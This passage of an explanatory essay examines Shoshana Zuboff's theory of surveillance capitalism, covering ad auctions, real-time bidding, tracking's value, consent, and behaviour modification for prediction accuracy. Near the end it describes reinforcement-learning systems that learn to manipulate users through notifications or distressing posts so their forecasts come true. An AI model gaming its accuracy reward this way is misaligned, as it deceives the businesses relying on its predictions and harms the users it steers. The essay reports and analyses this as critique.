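# Zuboff's surveillance capitalism and instrumentarian power: predicting and changing behaviour for profit

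## What Zuboff means by surveillance capitalism

Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economic order in which companies take human experience as free raw material for predicting and changing behaviour. Zuboff, an American social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, developed the idea mainly by studying Google and Facebook, but she also applies it to insurance, cars, education and health care. The term both describes this order and condemns it, though a reader can accept much of the description without the condemnation. Both appear in the dictionary-style entry that opens her 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and is repeated in her *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). Zuboff first describes an order that "claims human experience as free raw material" and soon calls it "a rogue mutation of capitalism".

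### From the workplace to Google

Zuboff's first book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), came out of a study of workplaces that were adopting computers. Zuboff observed that computers, like older machines, replace human labour, but also record the work they do. A supermarket scanner speeds up the queue, for example, and a manager can use the same scans to decide what to reorder. She coined the verb "informate" for this, and thought the records might either help ordinary workers understand the business or help their bosses watch them more closely.

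By the mid-1990s Zuboff had summarized her observations in three laws, which her paper *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022) restates. Under the prevailing economic system, companies will automate whatever they can and informate whatever they can. Where digital data can be used for surveillance and control, somebody will use them that way unless rights, laws, contracts or sanctions prevent it. Much of her later theory is already in these laws, especially in the condition that such restraints can prevent this use.

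Her next book, *The Support Economy* (2002), written with her husband, the businessman James Maxmin, was more hopeful. It argued that digital technology could let companies organise themselves around what individuals need. But early web firms seemed more interested in advertising and in tracking cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, as Zuboff told the Harvard Gazette in *High tech is watching you* (2019). For a while she attributed this to trial and error, but by 2007 she had concluded that a new variant of capitalism was taking hold. Early in 2012 she heard Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chair, say in a speech, "We don't sell your data", and, as she told The Intercept (2019), she started phoning data scientists.

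Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, dates the public version of Zuboff's theory to a series of articles that began in 2013 in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The Harvard Gazette credits her with coining the phrase "surveillance capitalism" in 2014, but *Book review*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says she popularised a phrase she had not invented. She first set out the idea academically in her article *Big Other* (2015). The title is her name for the networked sensors, software and devices through which companies exercise a new kind of power, which she later called instrumentarian. Her 2019 book, with more than 500 pages of text before the notes, is the fullest version of the theory.

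### The theory in five claims

Zuboff writes expansively, so her argument is easier to examine as a chain of five claims. The example here is an ordinary running app that maps a route and reports the pace. The app is invented, but *How Google Discovered the Value of Surveillance* (Zuboff, 2019) lists "your run in the park" among the things that companies now record.

1. Companies record experience. The phone logs where the runner goes, how fast and at what hour, and a watch adds the heart rate. For Zuboff the important point is that the run was a private experience first, and that the company decided on its own authority to turn it into data.
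2. They keep a surplus. The app needs the route to draw the map, and its maker may need thousands of routes to measure distance better. Neither purpose requires a record of the café where the runner stops on Saturdays. Zuboff's term for such extra records is behavioural surplus: data beyond what a company needs to run or improve the service that collects them.
3. They compute predictions. From the surplus, software estimates how likely this runner is to buy new shoes within the month. An estimate of this kind, about a person or a group, is a prediction product.
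4. Businesses pay for the predictions. A shoe company pays to put its advertisement in front of the runners with the highest estimates. Zuboff calls the place where this happens a behavioural futures market, on the model of the exchanges where traders buy and sell next season's wheat.
5. Companies change behaviour so that the outcome becomes surer. The app might offer a badge for a route that ends outside the shoe shop. Zuboff's own example is a "buy" button that appears on the phone just as the runner's endorphins rise at the end of a run. She calls the gains from stepping in like this, instead of only watching, economies of action.

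A company could carry out every step up to the sale without trying to influence anyone. Zuboff thinks competition keeps companies from stopping there. They compete to sell predictions, so each needs better ones. More data and more varied data help, but she told the Harvard Gazette that companies eventually found they also had to intervene in behaviour. Her account is therefore also a claim about economic pressure, which is harder to establish than any single practice.

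The claims also need different kinds of evidence. An engineer can inspect the traffic that leaves a phone and see what an app records. Deciding what counts as surplus is harder, because a company can nearly always reply that the data improve the service, and a runner who wanted new shoes may agree. If a shoe company pays for a prediction, that shows the company expects to profit, but not that the prediction is good. Testing whether behaviour changed requires a comparison with what the runner would have done without the badge or the button.

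### Who pays whom in online advertising

Zuboff thinks surveillance capitalism began in advertising, where four parties matter. The user usually pays nothing. The platform, a company such as Google or Facebook that runs the service, records what users do and sells the chance to show them advertisements. The advertiser pays the platform, often for each click or each thousand displays. A data broker combines records from apps, shops and other sources into profiles and sells them, typically to businesses that want to know more about people than their own records reveal. For example, the maker of a free running app might earn money by showing a runner an advertisement for shoes, and again by selling the runner's location records to a broker, which the runner doesn't see.

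Strictly speaking, the shoe company buys a display or a click, not a list of forecasts. The platform keeps the forecasts and uses them to decide which advertisement to show to whom. Zuboff calls the click-through rate, the share of an advertisement's displays that users click, the first globally successful prediction product, and Google learned to estimate that rate in advance. "Selling predictions" therefore has to include using a prediction to serve a paying business. On that reading, Schmidt's sentence and Zuboff's theory can both be true, because Google can keep the data to itself and still make money from it.

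Companies do share some data, however. In real-time bidding, an automated auction held while a page loads, an exchange sends details about the person viewing the page to companies that may want to bid. An industry body's list of categories for these people has nearly 400 entries, including "Coffee/Tea", "Incontinence" and "Panic/Anxiety Disorders". Zuboff relies here on research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which found that these auctions expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. Google alone was sending such data to 4,698 firms in the United States. The council campaigns against the practice. Its figures count transmissions, and neither the council nor Zuboff can say how many recipients kept or used the data.

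### Users as raw material

Zuboff thinks the product of surveillance capitalism is the prediction of users' behaviour, so she rejects the saying "If it's free, then you are the product." She sees users as the raw material. They aren't customers, since they pay no price, or workers, since they draw no wage and don't operate the machinery. A runner whose data is used to forecast shoe purchases is roughly like the iron ore used to make a car.

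Much of the theory depends on this wording. A company that relies on customers has to keep them reasonably content, and one that relies on workers has to bargain with them. Zuboff thinks that twentieth-century firms needed the public in both roles, which gave the public some power over them, and that people who serve only as raw material have no such power.

Zuboff's claim that users are not customers fits a free search engine better than most other products. Many running apps charge a monthly fee. One of her main examples is the Nest thermostat, a heating control from Google's parent company that learns a household's habits. People buy it in a shop, and she calls its buyer "the customer" in the same text where she denies that users are customers. She answers that such products are mostly hosts for collecting data. That may be right about some devices, but a buyer can still return the thermostat,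 and a free service that loses its users soon has nothing to offer advertisers. Many economists would describe a platform as a two-sided market, a business that has to attract two groups at once. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff rejects that description because she considers only the dealings with advertisers to be genuine market transactions.

### The technology and the logic that directs it

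Zuboff argues that surveillance capitalism is distinct from the technology it uses. It depends on sensors, algorithms and platforms, but the same technology could serve other ends. Zuboff writes, "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet".

Zuboff's best illustration compares the "Aware Home" with the Nest thermostat. Computer scientists and engineers at Georgia Tech planned the Aware Home in 2000, with sensors that would follow the occupants from room to room and even track their medical conditions. The design was a closed loop, in which all the information would stay on computers that the occupants wore, and they would decide who else saw it. The Nest thermostat also senses movement and learns habits, but it uploads its records to Google's servers, under terms that let other parties have some of them. Two University of London scholars calculated that a buyer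 who connected the thermostat to its whole range of compatible devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts.

The comparison shows that a house can sense its occupants without sending data about them to a company. It is weaker evidence that such a house could succeed as a business, because the Aware Home was a university project and never had to make money. A running app could likewise store every route on the phone and charge a fee, but Zuboff's account of competition gives some reason to doubt that it would survive against free rivals that collect everything.

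The distinction matters to Zuboff because it affects what the law can do. In 2009, when people learned how long Google kept search histories, Schmidt explained that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff objects that retention is a company's commercial choice rather than an inherent property of search engines, so a legislature can forbid it.

### Four stages

In the 2022 paper, Zuboff presents her theory as a history in four stages. Companies first turn human behaviour into a commodity by recording it, extracting the surplus, and making and selling predictions. The largest companies then come to dominate the computing power and expertise that turn data into knowledge, so they know much more about society than society knows about them. Next they learn to steer behaviour from a distance; her main example is Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Finally they grow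 strong enough to impose terms on governments, as she believes Apple and Google did during the pandemic, when public authorities wanted contact-tracing apps and the two companies controlled the phones. At every stage she looks for a new way of making money, a government power that passes into private hands, and a new harm to society.

She presents the stages as simplified types that show an inner logic, and she applies them to the institution as a whole rather than to any one firm. This makes the scheme hard to refute. If a company collects data for years and never steers anyone's behaviour, that doesn't disprove the scheme, because another company may have used data to steer people.

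Because each stage builds on the one before, Zuboff thinks it hopeless to attack the later harms, for instance by labelling false posts, while the data collection continues. She wants democracies to abolish secret mass extraction of data. She maintains this position in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026), where she compares the companies' practices with child labour and slavery, which societies also had to abolish.

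### What kind of evidence she uses

Zuboff studies what companies write and say about themselves, talks to people who work for them, and interprets what she finds using social theorists such as Marx, Durkheim, Arendt and Polanyi. For the 2019 book she studied patents, earnings calls, speeches and company policies, and between 2012 and 2015 she interviewed 52 data scientists from 19 companies. In an interview posted by the Social Science Research Council, she traces the term "surveillance capitalism" to her reading of early documents, speeches and patents, mostly Google's. The 2015 article relies heavily on two papers by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Varian listed four uses for the computers that now mediate most transactions: extracting and analysing data, writing contracts that rely on closer monitoring, personalising services, and running continuous experiments. Zuboff reads the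 list as a guide to the logic of the whole business.

Material like this is most useful as evidence of what people in the industry wanted to do. A Google patent application from 2003, which Zuboff quotes, describes how to infer facts that users had left out "because of privacy considerations". Google's engineers had plainly thought about how to get information that users chose to withhold, and the company wanted to own the method. The application doesn't show whether Google ever used the method, on how many people, or how often the inferences were right.

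Her interviews have a similar limit. For the 2022 paper she interviewed six people, all anonymous, of whom two were data scientists she already knew and four were European officials who had dealt with the pandemic apps. She was struck by how far they agreed, but they are a small sample and all had a part in the same episode. For the 2019 book, the chief data scientist of an American drugstore chain told her "You can make people do things with this technology", even if only five per cent of them. This is a frank statement of purpose from someone who designed such systems for a living, but it is very weak evidence of their effect because it includes no comparison with shoppers whom the system left alone.

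## How recorded behaviour becomes a prediction for sale

### Google's turn to advertising

In its first years, Google logged what people typed and which results they clicked. Nobody had planned to make money from these logs, and Zuboff writes that the company at first treated them as waste. Its engineers then worked out how to use them to improve the search engine. If most people who search for "marathon" skip the top result and click the third, the third should probably move up. Zuboff calls this loop the behavioural value reinvestment cycle. Google had very little income at this stage, and in Zuboff's terms there was no surplus, because users got back what they gave away in the form of better results.

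The collapse of internet shares in 2000 and 2001 put Google in danger. According to Zuboff, investors were threatening to leave, and the founders, who had planned to license the search engine to other businesses, had not yet found a way to make money from it. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their advertisements would appear beside. Google now took over part of the matching and used its logs to estimate which advertisements people would click. Zuboff dates behavioural surplus from this change, when Google began using the logs to benefit someone other than the searcher. Douglas Edwards, a former colleague, recalls that co-founder Larry Page said in 2001, "If we did have a category, it would be personal information".

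Google's revenue rose 3,590%, from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, an increase Zuboff calls a "surveillance dividend". But the company's accounts suggest that surveillance was only part of the reason. Advertising already made up 77% of revenue in 2001, according to Google's *Form S-1*, the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public in 2004. In early 2002 Google began charging for its self-service advertisements by the click instead of by the display, and many more advertisers signed up. It also began placing advertisements on other companies' websites. The annual results published by Google (2005) show that about half of the 2004 revenue came from these partner sites, and the $3.2 billion includes the large share that Google passed on to them.

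Revenue from Google's own sites grew roughly 24-fold in three years, from $67 million to about $1.6 billion. Better prediction must have contributed, but so did a growing audience and a new way of charging, and the accounts don't separate their effects. Google credited the 2004 growth on its own sites both to more visits and to its "accumulated knowledge" of how to earn money from them.

It is also unclear how personal the early predictions were. The prospectus describes advertisements that Google matched to search terms or page content, then ranked partly by click-through rate. This rate records behaviour, but only the combined response of users to an advertisement, so Google could calculate it without knowing anything about the person searching. The Stanford economists Levin and Milgrom (2009) noted in *Online Advertising* that even at the end of the decade, advertisers in search auctions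 could not vary their bids by a user's demographic group or browsing history. Someone who types "running shoes" has already told the company most of what a shoe seller wants to know. Much of the revenue that Zuboff attributes to surveillance probably came from advertisements matched to such searches.

The 2003 patent application shows Google's engineers shifting their focus from the search to the person, even one who had supplied no information. But advertising was already bringing in more than $900 million a year by then, so this method can't explain the first surge in revenue. Google later built profiles of this kind. It may add a sports interest to the account of someone who watches many sports videos, according to an undated Google help page. If most visitors to the sites a person views are women, Google may label that person's browser "female". Such guesses will often be wrong about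 individuals but can still be useful to an advertiser buying a million displays.

Facebook copied the business in 2008 by hiring Sheryl Sandberg, who had run Google's online advertising. Users had typed in their own names, friends and tastes, and Sandberg observed that Facebook had "better information than anyone else". Zuboff cites a 2016 company document about a system that took in trillions of data points a day and produced more than six million predictions a second. These numbers measure the system's capacity, not how often its predictions came true.

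### More data, and more kinds of data

Zuboff thinks competition puts two pressures on companies that sell predictions. One is the extraction imperative, the pressure to collect more data than their rivals. A Silicon Valley data scientist told her that practically all software designers now assume they should collect everything.

The other pressure is to collect more varied data, and Zuboff borrows the term "economies of scope" for what a company gains by doing so. Companies can follow people beyond the web into the car, the kitchen and the street, or they can collect more intimate data about their voices, faces and moods.

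Basic statistics shows why the volume and variety of data contribute differently to predictions. Suppose that 2% of people click a certain shoe advertisement, and a platform estimates that rate, p, from n displays. The typical error of its estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 0.14 percentage points after 10,000 displays and 0.014 after a million. A hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise, but the first estimate was already good enough for most purposes.

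But the 2% may be an average of runners, who click 3.5% of the time, and campers, who click 0.5% of the time. Showing the advertisement more times won't reveal whether the next person to see it is a runner or a camper. A new fact about that person, such as a visit to a running website that morning, might reveal it.

The amount of data still matters for predicting rare events. If one display in 10,000 leads to a purchase, a million displays produce only about a hundred purchases, and the estimated purchase rate will typically be off by about 10%. A platform that wants to predict sales for thousands of small shops therefore has a use for enormous amounts of data.

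The extraction imperative has a sound basis, though Zuboff writes as if it had no limit. A company gains from another kind of data only while the better predictions earn more than the data cost to collect, store and defend in court. Recording one more click costs very little, so the limit may be distant, but it may be much closer for the data Zuboff finds most alarming. For example, she mentions software that infers emotions and sexual preference from eye movements, but she doesn't show that such inferences help companies sell products.

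### One auction, step by step

When someone opens a news site on a phone, the page often loads with an empty ad space, which the site fills through an auction called real-time bidding.

1. The publisher's software offers the space to an exchange.
2. The exchange broadcasts a "bid request" to companies that may want the space. The request can be as basic as the type of phone and the country, according to the ICO (2019), Britain's data protection regulator, or can include the sites a person has visited and the health condition they have been searching for. ICCL's *RTB online ad auctions*, from the Irish civil liberties council whose counts Zuboff uses, adds that it sometimes includes GPS coordinates. It also carries identification codes, with which a recipient can connect this request to earlier ones.
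3. Each bidder looks up the code in its own records and predicts how likely this person is to click. If a click is worth $1 to a shoe company and the predicted chance is 3.5%, the display is worth 3.5 cents to it.
4. The bids go back, the exchange picks a winner and sets a price, and the advertisement appears. All this takes milliseconds. The losing bidders have received the data as well.

A search engine or social network can keep the data and make the predictions itself. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the platform ranks them by the bid multiplied by the predicted click-through rate. If a shoe company bids $1.00 with a predicted rate of 1%, and a tent company bids $0.60 with a predicted rate of 3%, a thousand displays would bring in at most $10 from the shoe advertisement and $18 from the tent advertisement. The tent company therefore wins despite its lower bid.

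In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needs to stay ahead. Here the tent company has to match $10 with its 30 expected clicks, so it pays about 33 cents a click. Google's prospectus gives a simpler case, in which three advertisers with equal click-through rates bid $1.00, $0.60 and $0.50. The first pays $0.61, the second $0.51 and the third the minimum of $0.05.

The platform has a strong reason to predict the click rate accurately, because it loses money when it gets the rate wrong. If only 1% of users click the tent advertisement, the platform collects ten clicks at 33 cents, or $3.33. If it had predicted this rate, it would have shown the shoe advertisement and collected $6, because the shoe company would have had to match the tent company's $0.60 bid over the same ten clicks. A click doesn't mean that the user bought anything, or that the advertisement caused any purchase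 the user did make.

Auction rules vary by market. According to *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt, 2026), search engines and online shops typically use a version of the second-price rule for search advertisements. Open exchanges usually make the winner pay its own bid. Advertisers may soon do less of the bidding themselves, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) finds that some organisations are already using or testing AI agents to set campaign goals.

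Anyone who puts a recording device between a phone and the internet can see some of this traffic. De Medeiros, Glatzl Junior and Lifschitz (2024), three computer scientists in Rio de Janeiro, did this while visiting samsung.com and reported the results in *Surveillance Capitalism Revealed*. The phone also contacted Facebook, Twitter, TikTok, Pinterest, an advertising exchange and a company that links one person's devices. The message to Facebook contained the address of the Samsung page and the phone's model number. When the researchers next opened a Brazilian news site, it was full of Samsung advertisements.

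The recorded messages are good evidence that the data was sent, but the advertisements are weaker evidence that it had any effect. The researchers do not report visiting the news site from a phone that had not already visited Samsung's site, and Samsung advertises heavily anyway.

### How often the auctions expose people

ICCL's *Note on scale of Real-Time Bidding data broadcasts* (May 2022) reports that the average American's activity and location were exposed 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. In Ohio the figure was 812, and Germans were exposed roughly once for every minute they spent online. California accounted for 35 billion broadcasts a day and Britain for 31.9 billion. The technology news site DIGIT reported a yearly total of 178 trillion broadcasts, 107 trillion in the United States and 71 trillion in Europe.

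These figures are rough estimates of scale. For example, the note puts American exposure 57% above European exposure, but the council's two daily averages differ by nearly a factor of two.

Most recipients probably decide in a few thousandths of a second not to bid. But even a company that never wins an auction could assemble a history of where a phone has been.

An ad exchange could run its auction with much less data. In advice to the British government on changing the rules for online advertising, the ICO (2026) lists what bidders might receive instead: the type of device and browser, the city or region, the time of day, and a broad category for what the user is reading. It also considers a looser alternative, closer to present practice, that would let companies keep sharing internet addresses widely for purposes such as detecting fraud. The industry could adopt this alternative faster.

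### Why better targeting can lower the price

Whether a platform earns more by knowing more about its users depends on who is bidding, as a small example shows.

For example, a platform might show one advertisement to each of 1,000 users. Half of them click a shoe advertisement 3.5% of the time and a tent advertisement 0.5% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. Each click is worth $1 to the seller. If the platform can't tell the two halves apart, users click either advertisement 2% of the time on average, which yields 20 clicks. If it can, it shows each user the one they are more likely to click and gets 35 clicks, so targeting creates $15 of extra value.

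If the platform sells each display in a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Each bidder does best to bid what the display is worth to them, because their own bid affects only whether they win.

| | Clicks | Platform earns with one seller of each good | Platform earns with two sellers of each good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 20 | $20 | $20 |
| Targeted | 35 | $5 | $35 |

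Without targeting, a display is worth 2 cents to every seller. The winner pays the runner-up's 2 cents, and 1,000 displays bring in $20.

With targeting and only one seller of each good, the shoe seller values a display to a likely shoe buyer at 3.5 cents, while the tent seller values it at half a cent. The shoe seller wins and pays half a cent. The reverse happens for the other 500 users, so the platform earns $5 and the sellers get clicks worth $35. Targeting has improved the platform's product but cut its income by three quarters.

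If a second shoe seller joins the auction, two bidders value the display at 3.5 cents, so the winner pays 3.5 cents. If a second tent seller joins too, the platform collects all $35 and the sellers keep nothing. Targeting adds the same $15 of value with or without the extra sellers, but who gets it depends on how much the sellers compete. A platform with only one shoe seller could instead set a minimum price of, say, 3 cents, though how high it can set that price depends on whether the seller can advertise elsewhere.

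Economists call a market with few serious bidders thin. Levin and Milgrom illustrate the danger with a platform that sells ten similar advertising displays. If it sells them as a single category, eleven serious bids are enough for a competitive price. If it sells them in ten separate auctions, it needs twenty, two in each. They also cite a 2009 Forbes article, which reported that Facebook was suggesting advertisers pay 3 to 13 cents a click to reach Harvard economics majors, but 54 to 71 cents to reach Harvard graduates in general. These were suggested prices for one small group, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

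*Targeting in Advertising Markets* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2010) uses a more general model, in which the price of advertisements first rises and then falls as targeting improves. But according to Tunuguntla and colleagues, most studies of actual markets find that richer information raises prices and publishers' revenue. Popular categories such as running shoes usually attract many bidders, so the $35 outcome is probably more typical of the big platforms than the $5 one.

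Tunuguntla and colleagues also show how a platform might avoid the problem altogether. Their simplest case has a single advertiser and two kinds of user, and the advertiser's value for each kind is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If the platform reveals which kind of user is on offer, its best price is 50 cents, which the advertiser accepts half the time, for an average of 25 cents. If it reveals nothing, the advertiser must rely on the average of its two values, which is more likely to be near 50 cents than either value alone. The advertiser then accepts a price of about 41 cents two times in three, for an average of about 27 cents.

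Their proposal goes further by having the platform ask for a separate bid on every kind of user, without revealing which kind has arrived. In simulations with bidding data from a large online retailer, this raised the platform's revenue by 91% over the usual second-price auction.

In their model, a platform earns most when it knows as much as possible about its users and tells bidders as little as possible. For companies like Google and Facebook, which make their own predictions, this is a better economic argument for the extraction imperative than Zuboff's. It also makes Schmidt's "We don't sell your data" sound more like sensible business policy than a scruple. Publishers that broadcast their users' data through open exchanges are in a weaker position, since every detail they reveal also gives some bidders a reason to stay away.

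### What tracking adds

Researchers have tried to estimate what behavioural data is worth by comparing what advertisers pay when they can follow a user and when they can't. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, examined sales on an American advertising exchange. Advertisements shown to users who had opted out of behavioural advertising fetched 52% less than comparable advertisements shown to other users. However, people who opt out may be unusual in other ways, and advertisers might have paid less for them anyway.

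An experiment that Google reported in 2019 avoids this difficulty. The company disabled third-party cookies, which firms use to follow a browser from site to site, for a random selection of users. At 500 large publishers, revenue from those users fell by an average of 52%. Google had an interest in the result, because browser makers and regulators were then discussing whether to restrict such cookies. The experiment also left most users trackable, so advertisers could move their spending to them. If nobody were trackable, advertisers couldn't do that, and the loss would probably be smaller.

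In the same year, Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found a much smaller effect. They studied millions of advertisements on the websites of one American media company and, after adjusting for differences between users, estimated that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4%. Their study covered only one company and had no random assignment, so Google's experiment is the better guide to what happens when a few users lose their cookies. Neither study shows what would happen if all users lost them.

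A larger test came in April 2021, when Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors the following February that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or between 8% and 9% of its revenue the year before. This was an executive's estimate, made when Meta was also losing users' attention to TikTok and it was convenient to blame Apple. Guy Aridor and colleagues later found that online shops that had relied heavily on Meta's advertising had larger losses than shops that had relied on it less, which suggests that at least part of the damage was real.

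The most careful evidence on Meta comes from Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman, Bradley Shapiro and Robert Moakler, some of whom had worked for the company. They studied what advertisers gain from off-site data, which records what people do on the advertisers' own websites and apps. Meta normally uses this data to find people who are likely to buy. For part of each campaign, the researchers had Meta look instead for people who were likely to click, which it can predict from behaviour on its own services. They also kept some users from seeing the advertisements, so they could count only the customers gained through the advertising.

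In the 2022 version of their paper, the median cost of gaining one more customer was $43.88 with off-site data and would rise 37% to $60.19 without it. Small advertisers lost the most. Off-site data is valuable, but advertising on Meta would still bring in customers without it.

Google earned about $295 billion from advertising worldwide in 2025 and Meta about $196 billion, according to their annual results. All internet advertising in the United States came to $294.6 billion that year, up 13.9% from the year before, according to an industry count reported by Advanced Television (2026). These sums show how much businesses pay to reach people online, but not how much of that they pay for surveillance. A search engine could still sell an advertisement next to results for "running shoes" if it deleted its data about users every day.

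The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) finds that advertisers and publishers still lack the information they need to decide where to spend their money, despite recent rules meant to provide it.

### Whether users agreed to the trade

Many people would say that users have nothing to complain about, because they get search, maps and email free, know that advertising pays for them, and can change the settings if they mind. Data from Johnson, Shriver and Du seem to support this view. Americans regularly tell pollsters that they worry about privacy, but only 0.23% of the American advertisements in the data went to people who had opted out. People who hold this view treat that behaviour as better evidence than the poll answers.

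But to opt out, those users had to notice a tiny icon in the corner of an advertisement, guess what it meant and follow it. Apple's prompt showed users the choice without their having to look for it. Flurry, an app analytics company, estimated a year later that about a quarter of users allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, another such company, put the figure at just under half among people who saw the prompt.

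A great many people refused once they could do it with a single tap, so the 0.23% can't be a good measure of how many are content. Apple's wording wasn't neutral either, since Apple asked people whether an app could "track" them and left the app to explain what the tracking paid for.

Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper tested more directly whether people knowingly trade their data in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans. They found that 58% both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. They call this resignation. Resignation would produce the same behaviour as consent, since a resigned person also clicks "accept".

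Google's founders do not seem to have assumed that users would agree to the collection of their data if they knew about it. Edwards recalls that Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot and endanger our ability to gather data". The company did tell investors in its prospectus that people had objected to having advertisements matched to the contents of their email.

Zuboff replies that choice is largely a fiction, because what people decide to share matters little next to what companies capture and infer without asking. This is hard to deny for some of the data. The visitor to samsung.com chose to deal with Samsung, but it's a stretch to say they made a bargain with TikTok. European law requires explicit consent for collecting health and other sensitive data. In 2019 the British regulator concluded that the advertising industry was collecting such data without that consent, according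 to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *ICO Update Report On Adtech And Real Time Bidding*.

Enforcement has been slow. Ireland's regulator fined Google €403 million in September 2026 over location data that the company used in advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Ireland fines Google €403m over location data flagged in 2018*, notes that the case took nearly eight years.

None of this proves that users would reject the trade if they understood it. A person can refuse tracking when refusal is free and still prefer advertisements to a monthly bill. This objection holds up fairly well for a search engine that shows an advertisement related to the search, because the user can see both what they typed and what came back. It is much weaker for records that pass to companies the user has never heard of, because people can hardly weigh a trade they don't know they are making.

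## When a seller of predictions gains by changing behaviour

### The prediction imperative

Zuboff calls the pressure to make increasingly reliable predictions the prediction imperative. More varied data helps only up to a point, because even a very full record of what people have done leaves some doubt about what they will do next. According to Zuboff, companies gradually realised that the surest way to predict behaviour is "to intervene at its source and shape it".

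One of Zuboff's examples is a system that shuts off a car's engine when the driver is late with an insurance payment. She also cites a research director at Gartner, a business advisory firm, who expected connected devices to let companies move from promising "guaranteed levels of performance" to promising "guaranteed outcomes". Zuboff points out that guaranteeing an outcome requires the power to bring it about.

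She is right about that, but the insurer in her example wants its money, not a prediction. Zuboff equates making a forecast come true with producing a result that a business customer pays for. She often adds a third aim, keeping people on a service so that they produce more data. Companies may well have all three aims, but these aims can require quite different treatment of the same person.

### Accuracy, results and retention

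Suppose the running app tells a shoe company that a certain runner will buy new shoes this month. If the shoe company pays for accurate forecasts, the app's maker has an incentive for accuracy. It gains when the forecast comes true, so it has a reason to make the purchase more likely. If the shoe company pays a commission on each pair sold, the app's maker has an incentive for results, because it gains from every extra sale, including sales to runners it had expected to buy nothing. If the app carries advertising or charges a subscription, its maker has an incentive for retention, because it gains when the runner keeps using the app, whether or not anyone buys shoes.

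Nudging a likely buyer towards the shop makes both the seller's forecast more accurate and a sale more likely. With an unlikely buyer, these two aims conflict. If a runner has only a 3.5% chance of buying new shoes, the safest forecast is that the runner won't buy, and the seller could make it safer still by talking the runner out of buying, which no shoe company would pay for.

The conflict can arise with real products too. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) mentions a Google Analytics service that estimates how likely a recently active user is to stay away from a company's app or website over the next seven days. A business mostly wants this estimate so it can win the user back. If it succeeds, the forecast that the user would leave is wrong.

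When Facebook offered advertisers a "loyalty prediction" service, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale worried that once Facebook had made a prediction, it would have "a financial interest in making it true". But he also noted that Facebook might instead try to show that it had helped prevent the predicted event. Facebook's preference would depend on what the advertiser was paying for.

### How an intervention changes prediction error

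Shmueli and Tafti work out what a platform could gain if it cared only about accuracy. They begin with a standard formula from statistics. For people with the same recorded characteristics, the expected squared error of a prediction is:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

For example, a platform might predict how many minutes a week a certain kind of driver will use its app while driving. Noise is the variation among drivers whose records look the same. Bias is the real average for such drivers minus the average the model predicts. Variance measures how much the prediction would change if the platform trained its model on a different sample.

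Data scientists normally reduce error by improving the prediction. A more flexible model reduces bias, more records reduce variance, and a new kind of fact can reduce noise, for example by separating runners from campers. No available record explains the remaining noise, so the platform can reduce it only by making the drivers behave more alike.

When the platform intervenes, the formula becomes:

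expected error = new noise + (effect + bias)² + variance

The effect here is the average change in behaviour that the intervention causes. Suppose these drivers use the app for 20 minutes a week on average, but the model predicts 26, so the bias is −6. With noise of 25 and variance of 4, the expected error is 25 + 36 + 4 = 65. If the platform sends enough notifications to raise the drivers' average by six minutes, the squared bias falls from 36 to zero and the error falls to 29. If the notifications also make the drivers more alike, cutting the noise to 9, the error falls to 13.

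If the noise stays the same, the platform reduces the error by causing any increase of less than 12 minutes, but a larger increase makes the prediction worse than it was at the start. The variance doesn't change, because it is a property of the model, not the drivers. A platform with too little training data therefore gains less from intervening, and its unstable predictions may lead it to push people erratically.

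Shmueli and Tafti imagine how a platform could use this to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurance company:

1. The platform takes a model that it has already trained on its own data.
2. It selects a sample of drivers and gives the insurer a forecast of how much each will use the app at the wheel in seven days' time.
3. During those seven days it varies the number and type of notifications, so that each driver's behaviour moves towards the forecast.
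4. The insurer compares the forecasts with what happened, likes what it sees and buys scores for other drivers.

Many platforms use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. If engineers reward such software for small prediction errors and let it control notifications, it may learn to reduce its errors by using notifications to change users' behaviour, even if nobody at the platform planned a fraud.

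The insurer will probably be disappointed. Nobody is adjusting the new drivers' notifications, so in the example above the error goes back to 65. Even for the original sample, the predictions may stay accurate only while the platform keeps treating those drivers the same way. An ordinary A/B test, which compares two randomly chosen groups, is unlikely to expose the problem, because the drivers the platform influenced will be spread evenly across both. The insurer would need to know how well the model predicted the behaviour of drivers the platform had left alone. Meanwhile, some drivers with high predicted risk have become more dangerous, which is against the insurer's interests.

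Their example of a stress-reduction app is worse. A platform predicts which of the app's users have a high risk of mental illness, and the app's maker wants to help those users. If the help works, many of them will stay well, and the predictions will look too pessimistic. The platform scores better for accuracy if the same people become ill, and it could make that more likely by showing them distressing posts. A business customer that plans to act on a warning shouldn't base its payment on whether the warning comes true.

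Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms change people's behaviour to improve predictions. Their formula also weakens Zuboff's argument in one respect, because the better a model already is, the less a platform needs to intervene to reach a given accuracy. For a company with enormous amounts of data and almost no bias, shifting people's average behaviour would make the predictions worse. Only making people more uniform would still help, and it's not obvious that many business customers would pay for that.

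### A hundred shoppers

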